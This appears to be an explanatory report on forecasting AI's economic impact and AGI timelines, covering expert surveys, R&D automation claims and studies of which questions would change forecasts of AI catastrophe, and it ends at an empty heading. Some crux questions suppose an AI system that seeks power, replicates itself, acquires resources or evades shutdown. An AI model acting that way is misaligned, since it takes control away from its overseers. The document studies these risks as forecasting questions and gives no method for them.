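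In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that heavy investment in information technology had barely shown up in productivity statistics. According to He and colleagues, the investments of the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only when companies also reorganised work, developed new skills and decentralised decisions. They see the same pattern in their company, where the doubling came after about nine months of use.

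Forecasters can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing statistic, however, because a technology that will never do much looks the same as one that is still at the bottom of the curve. Those who rely on it should say how long the dip will last and what they expect firms to be doing in the meantime. If adopters are not spending much on reorganisation, there is little reason to expect a later surge. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found could fit either forecast, since the losses will be temporary if firms can redesign how they review and release software but will last if human judgement at those stages is irreplaceable.

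### AI in the laboratories' own research

AI companies have the most experience in putting AI to work, and any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would begin with their research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the index could rise without any change in the work if a newer model rated AI's role more generously.

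OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

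Neither company's claim shows how much faster research is going. Suppose the people in a laboratory complete 100 tasks a month, and AI then adds 35 more. AI's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%. If the extra tasks are as valuable as the others, research is moving 35% faster, and the gain could be larger only if they are more valuable. If they are a tenth as valuable, research is moving 3.5% faster. If the laboratory's progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments, research may not be moving faster at all.

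At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had written about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. Output would have risen tenfold if people had kept producing as many pull requests as before and AI had supplied the rest. Instead, it roughly doubled, and the study's preferred estimate of AI's contribution is smaller still. AI had mostly taken over work that people would otherwise have done, while they spent their time directing and checking the AI. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026 is therefore compatible with a modest acceleration. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, although they also say that rising automation might not speed up progress.

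*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes an independent test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, since a system that satisfied the authors half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the outcome shows how a laboratory could automate much of its engineering while its research still depended on human judgement.

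*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for traces of AI in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests showed signs that AI had helped write the code. This is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace, and the laboratories' most important code is private. People were generally less likely to review pull requests with traces of AI, by a median of eight percentage points. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

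To measure acceleration, a laboratory would have to compare how long the same research advance takes with and without AI, using the same computing power. Staff estimates, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, are a poor substitute, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast is closer to what is needed, but more chips and staff could also have contributed. A laboratory could learn more by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. But the other teams would have to wait for a tool they wanted, and much the same problem spoiled METR's second experiment.

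## What experts predict, and where they disagree

Models, benchmarks and workplace studies each cover part of the question, so forecasters have to use judgement to combine them. Several surveys record how experts do this. The most useful has separate questions about what AI will be able to do and how that would affect the economy, so readers can see which of the two the experts disagree about.

### One survey and three scenarios

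Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample contains 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The paper usually combines the industry and policy groups as 52 "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average.

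Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
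- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days and outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI systems are as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The instructions also stressed that the scenarios describe capability rather than adoption, which regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay.

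Economists estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. On average, they gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving 45% to the slow scenario and 12.6% to the rapid one. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%.

Respondents then forecast the US economy, both unconditionally (given everything they believed about AI) and assuming each scenario in turn came true. The growth figures below are annual averages for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

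| Group | Growth, unconditional | Growth, rapid scenario | 80% range, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, unconditional | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

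The median economist therefore expects AI to improve a great deal but growth to be 2.5%, close to its recent rate of 2.4%. That is higher than most government and private forecasts. Of nine such forecasts for 2025 to 2029, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s have growth at 1.3% and 1.6% by then.

The 2.5% already includes some effect from AI. For 2025 to 2029, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

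0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Karger and colleagues calculate that one percentage point of extra growth a year on the rapid path would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than on the unconditional path. Still, no group's median is close to the 8% growth in the example of the two planners, and only the AI experts' range includes it.

Economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to be 4.2 points lower, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. The paper rounds this to 10 million jobs lost to AI. It also notes that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, so the gap does not measure AI's effect alone.

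### Capability or its effects

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the real debate resembles the one between the two planners, in that people disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and little about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

For growth, participation and several other outcomes, respondents gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and inferred what that person must expect if AI progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. The shares for economists are:

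| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| People disagree about what would happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| People disagree about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

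Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so an economist's middle forecast should not be treated as a firm belief. The disagreement between economists is nearly all about AI's effects. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about how capable AI will be.

Economists disagree about how capable AI will become. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they think the rapid scenario would add only about one percentage point to growth. Moving from 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they all believed that rapid progress would bring 8% growth, the same move would raise it by about 0.76 points. The disagreement about capability is therefore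 minor only if, as most of them believe, even very capable AI would change growth modestly.

The survey's dates also limit what it can establish. Growth "in 2030" means average growth from 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe capabilities reached by the end of 2030. AI that reached the rapid level late in the decade would come too late to affect that figure. For the 2050 forecasts, the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario for 2030 but expect very different AI in 2050, and the analysis would treat the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

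Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different levels of capability under the same label, because each scenario combines software with robotics and "rapid" has no upper limit. But they say that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That makes large misreadings unlikely, but it doesn't show that everyone assumed the same amount of progress. The survey is good evidence that economists disagree about the effects of AI, and weaker evidence that the disagreement has little to do with AI's capabilities.

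Differences in forecasts explain even less of the disagreement over policy. The public and economists make similar forecasts of growth and participation, yet 57.1% of the public would support a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Both groups favour retraining for displaced workers.

### Did respondents imagine the rapid scenario?

The economists who forecast 3.5% growth may not have pictured machines that outperform humans at most tasks. Some of their other answers for the rapid scenario raise the same doubt. They expect unemployment of 6% in 2050 and white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force, roughly as they do today. Superforecasters expect workers to use generative AI for only a third of their working hours by then, while economists expect 62%.

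In their written reasons, the economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study with academic partners, lists other reasons in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration could offset some of the gains. Several economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

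Respondents who forecast the highest growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of this. Some thought GDP might stop being a useful measure in such a world.

The economists' forecasts also have wide ranges around their medians. For labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the 80% range runs from 45.5% to 61%, and the pooled distribution gives about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45%. In that case, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. Many economists therefore took an extreme outcome seriously, even though it wasn't their central forecast.

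Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. Showing the charts to a random half of respondents could test this. As a partial check, a separate expert panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities but made much the same economic forecasts. Either these forecasts reflect settled views about how economies absorb technology, or respondents did not connect them closely to the scenarios.

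### Definitions and dates

Other surveys cover predictions of when AI will match or surpass people. The research project AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running one since 2016, surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

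The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar, since it covers every task and not only intellectual ones. The survey also asks about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation. The median dates for a 50% chance of each are:

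| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure for full automation, a median answer of 100 years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents for all four rounds.

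Respondents put full automation 56 years after the date when machines could do every task, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey question is about when machines could do every occupation, not when employers will have replaced everyone, so slow deployment should not explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Respondents may find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than taking over a surgeon's whole job.

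News reports usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. A planner who sees "2042" should remember that the same survey also produced a date of 2098 for what looks like nearly the same event.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their answers put that point 17 years away. It gave others fixed years and asked how likely the technology was by each one, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

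AI Impacts repeats its questions, so changes between its surveys are more reliable than the forecast dates. Researchers did expect earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, since even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years.

Between 2016 and 2023, rapid progress brought the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence 14 years closer, but their predictions about takeoff did not change. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The 2022 and 2023 surveys produced the same two figures.

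### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters. For the survey of April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

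The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the unconditional median is around 2057. Medians from many people do not combine exactly, but including that 20% clearly moves the date later by several years.

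Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues explain that such questions depend on stated capability thresholds, some of which include robotics. Passing a fixed list of tests is easier than outperforming top professionals in every office job, so the Metaculus dates and the panel's date do not contradict each other. On an even looser definition, 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 poll said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

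But definitions cannot explain every gap. The panel's definition of AGI does not require physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much as a person, while AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people. The panel's milestone should therefore come first, yet its forecast date is eight years later. The two surveys asked different people, and the panel's question also requires a majority to agree that AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

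Some of the panel's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with recent trends. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert thought it would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If it kept doubling at the UK AI Security Institute's estimated rate of once every 4.2 months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months. Experts who chose 2030 must have expected a sharp slowdown, distrusted the measure, or not extrapolated the trend.

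The panel has nonetheless raised its estimate of AI's importance. On average, experts now give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will matter more. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

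### What a median can hide

The median forecast can be one that few experts hold. In the panel's first report, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The optimistic quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and the pessimistic quarter gave it a 30% chance. These gaps could reflect two camps or a single group whose views are spread evenly between the extremes, and a planner needs the full distribution to tell which.

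Medians are still worth publishing because combining many forecasts cancels out some individual errors. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results because they expect them to be more accurate. They built the pooled distributions separately to show disagreement.

Medians can also exaggerate a change in opinion. AI Impacts asked in 2023 and 2024 about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

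The wording of the risk question also matters. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for a version that asked only about catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI, although that version covers fewer ways for things to go wrong. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar answers, each with a median of at least 5%. That supports the claim that researchers take the risk seriously, but it does not make either figure a precise estimate.

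Even the organisers of a survey can misread its questions. The first panel report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match. An expert who was certain that exactly 23 of every 100 panellists would choose it would answer 23% while giving it no chance of winning a majority. The Institute corrected the wording in response to a reader's criticism, according to a thread on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, but Wladawsky-Berger's summary still uses the original wording.

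### Who answers the surveys

Most people who receive these surveys do not answer them. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers for its 2024 round, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The missing researchers may expect faster progress. Wladawsky-Berger notes that leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, although they have a commercial interest in AI.

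The 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15%, and critics also doubted that so many respondents could all be experts. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a defender replied that the low response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. The defender added that the survey was meant to reach people who publish machine-learning research and never described them as experts on risk. Few of them had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. AI Impacts also found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That rules out some obvious distortions, but not the possibility that people who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

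Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, or about 3%. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates. The 69 were younger, less senior and more often European than the economists invited. The researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which made little difference to the main results. The weighting corrects for experience and region but not for an unusual interest in AI, which might lead someone to spend eight hours on such a survey.

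The best reply to the concern about samples is that opinions differ more within each group than between groups. AI experts expect 5.3% growth in the rapid scenario and economists expect 3.5%, but the economists' 80% range is six percentage points wide. Changing the mix of the two groups would therefore move the median by less than the uncertainty around it. The choice of sample would matter more if the people who refused to take part held views that hardly anyone in the sample held, and the survey cannot rule that out.

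## Which answers would change the forecasts most

Surveys show how much experts disagree, but a planner also needs to know which answers would change their forecasts. The value of information for a forecast is the average shift that an answer would cause, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. It is a better guide than the largest possible shift, which may depend on a very unlikely event. Working out whether the shift would also change a decision takes a separate calculation.

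### A dull event and a dramatic one

The sceptical planner in the earlier example gave the fast future, with growth of 8% a year, a 10% chance. Suppose this planner also sees a 20% chance that AI systems will be doing most frontier AI research by 2030. If they are, the planner will raise the chance of the fast future to 30%. If they aren't, the planner will lower it to 5%. These invented numbers are consistent, because they average out at the starting forecast:

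0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The forecast has a one-in-five chance of rising by 20 points and a four-in-five chance of falling by five, so the expected shift is:

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points

Percentage points can mislead when probabilities are low. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% makes an outcome eleven times as likely, yet it counts the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. Mutual information avoids this problem. It is the average amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

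H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit, the most that a yes-or-no outcome can have. The planner starts at H(0.10), or 0.469 bits, and would have 0.881 bits after a yes and 0.286 bits after a no. The mutual information is therefore:

0.469 − (0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286) ≈ 0.06 bits

On average, learning the answer would reduce the planner's starting uncertainty by about 14%. A yes would leave the planner less sure, because it would move the probability from 10% to 30%, which is closer to a coin toss. But a no is four times as likely, and it would reduce the uncertainty enough to bring the average down.

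A more dramatic event would be a large economy growing by 20% in a single year before 2030. The planner gives this a 0.5% chance, but would be 90% sure of the fast future if it happened.

| Event | Chance | Fast future if it happens | Fast future if it doesn't | Expected shift | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most frontier AI research | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 0.064 bits |
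| A large economy grows 20% in a year | 0.5% | 90% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 0.013 bits |

The year of 20% growth scores far lower on both measures because the planner will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which barely changes the forecast. The fast future has a 10% probability, of which only 0.45 percentage points come from worlds with such a year (0.5% × 90%). Six points come from worlds in which AI does most of the research (20% × 30%). A rare event can still rank high if the outcome is just as rare, because the event may then account for much of the outcome's probability.

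### Interviewing experts to build conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this kind of measure to look for good questions about AI risk. They chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the outcome, defining it as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

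Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then named events that would substantially change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they gave a revised chance of extinction. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and ends each branch with a different forecast. An interviewee whose events produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

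Few of the events were precise enough to forecast, so the researchers turned them into 75 questions with detailed criteria. Eight superforecasters rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. Thirteen questions eventually went to a slower survey, which allowed about 20 minutes for each. Eleven experts concerned about AI risk also rated random selections of the questions, so only four to six of them rated each question. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

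Each score below is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. For the planner's more ordinary event, that share was 14%.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, the internet or some housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
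| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly learned more from questions about concrete harms, and the experts from whether anyone had solved alignment. If no capable, aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would be more worried but the superforecasters slightly less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of such a system as a sign that nobody had built AGI.

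The exact ranking deserves little weight. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% for this person because half of the extinction risk lay in worlds where the event occurred. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. The researchers kept such answers because an outlier among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it lets one person decide which question comes first. Neither group's ratings showed a statistically significant difference between any two questions.

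### Popular questions and informative ones

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. Learning whether a language model would beat the best chess players, or whether AI would make a film, would barely change the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction.

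The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions. Most of the 13 had already scored well in the quick round, and the same superforecasters rated them both times. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people forecast many popular questions because the answers interest them, not to learn about anything else. Still, alignment and harms from AI made up 40% of the topics in the interview questions and only 19% on the platforms, so a planner who relied on popular questions would miss much of what worries experts.

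The method takes a lot of time from experts, who had little to spare, and an attempt to reduce the burden did not work. In the quick round, five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for them. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. A question about AI systems buying goods by themselves, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the early ratings, came second among the experts. Many of the 62 questions that never reached the slower survey may therefore have been better than some that did.

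### An attempt to close the gap

The same institute tried a more direct approach in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

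Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these cruxes, and about an hour on each of four questions that had been developed in more detail.

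The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI after GPT-4's release. Each side could describe the other's best arguments well, so the gap is unlikely to come from simple misunderstanding.

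The table uses the same kind of score as before, but for the median person on each side. The deadline for every event is 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem agree on a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
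| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 0.00% | 0.00% |

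Each side's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Otherwise, their top questions hardly overlapped. The concerned participants' questions were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and whether AI systems had sought power. Research that answered one side's questions might therefore not change the other's forecasts. For example, if alignment researchers did not become less worried, the gap between the two sides would widen, because the concerned participants would become slightly more worried and most sceptics would not change their forecasts.

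The group medians understate how much individuals could learn, because people within each group had different cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues used each person's best question, the median score was 5.3% for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics. A planner who wants to know what would change a colleague's mind should ask that colleague instead of looking up the group's list.

### Why near-term growth was a weak crux

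The zero for economic growth is surprising, since so much of the debate about AI concerns the economy. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and many did not think 4% growth, which the United States had achieved in the late 1990s, would be especially unusual.

Much faster growth would be more informative, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. The concerned group would learn more from whether world growth exceeds 15% in any year by 2070 than from any question due by 2030. The growth question scored 8.9% for them and 0.02% for the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an economy can grow that fast only if people have AI under control. Others took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough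 to be dangerous.

These scores apply only to forecasts of existential catastrophe. For the two planners' electricity forecasts, several years of 4% growth would be among the most informative events. A list of cruxes is useful only for the outcome it was written for, so a planner who forecasts a different outcome has to rank the questions again.

### The best shared crux

To find questions that might bring the two sides together, the researchers calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between every concerned participant and every sceptic. The question about METR did best. In one pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly would. If METR did not find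 them by the end of 2030, the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

The pair's combined forecast gave a positive finding a 22% chance. Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%. Most of it would come from the concerned side lowering its forecast after years without a positive finding, so even resolving this crux would not bring the two sides to a forecast midway between them.

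The Forecasting Research Institute argues that no single question is likely to do much for people who disagree a great deal, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. This is too strong as a general claim. One answer would settle the whole dispute between the two planners. The participants in the collaboration, however, disagree about what the evidence would mean. The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it did not. If this sceptic adopted the concerned group's 25% chance of the finding, the forecast would rise only to:

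0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

That is still far below 20%, so almost none of the gap comes from different expectations about this event.

### Disagreements about outlook

Both sides thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and they thought societies might decide not to deploy powerful systems.

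The two sides were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included less extreme disasters, such as the loss of half the world's population. The concerned group gave at least one such outcome a 40% chance, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing and about whether a disaster would kill nearly everyone, and no event before 2030 can reveal much about either.

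Their starting assumptions also differed. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned participants might make longer arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would happen, rather than because they like theory in general. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Comparing the same people's forecasts on unrelated topics could show whether their outlooks differ beyond AI.

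### How far to trust conditional probabilities

Every score in these studies depends on people's estimates of how they would react to events that have not happened. The METR question is a rough test of those estimates, because participants answered it twice with only slightly different wording. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. For the median sceptic, the question's score rose from 0.05% to 0.90%, an eighteenfold difference that is larger than most of the differences between questions.

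Some conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought a serious warning from AI would make extinction more likely, since it might frighten governments into action. A warning could reduce the risk and also be evidence that the risk had been higher than people thought. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have forecast the combined result. Their answers therefore show what to believe after an event, but not whether causing or preventing it would make people safer.

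A question's score also depends on the beliefs of the person giving it. Two AI incidents that killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the question scored close to zero because sceptics gave it a chance of about 0.2%. If they have badly underestimated that chance, the score understates how useful the question is. A planner should therefore keep a separate list of unlikely events that would change a forecast drastically.

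Scores for single questions also don't measure the combined effect of several answers. Seven superforecasters in the conditional-trees study considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. They estimated that extinction would be about 11 times as likely as they currently thought if all four events happened, and about a third as likely if none did. The adversarial collaboration did not measure combinations, so adding up its scores could count the same evidence twice or overlook events that matter only together.

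### What has changed since 2023

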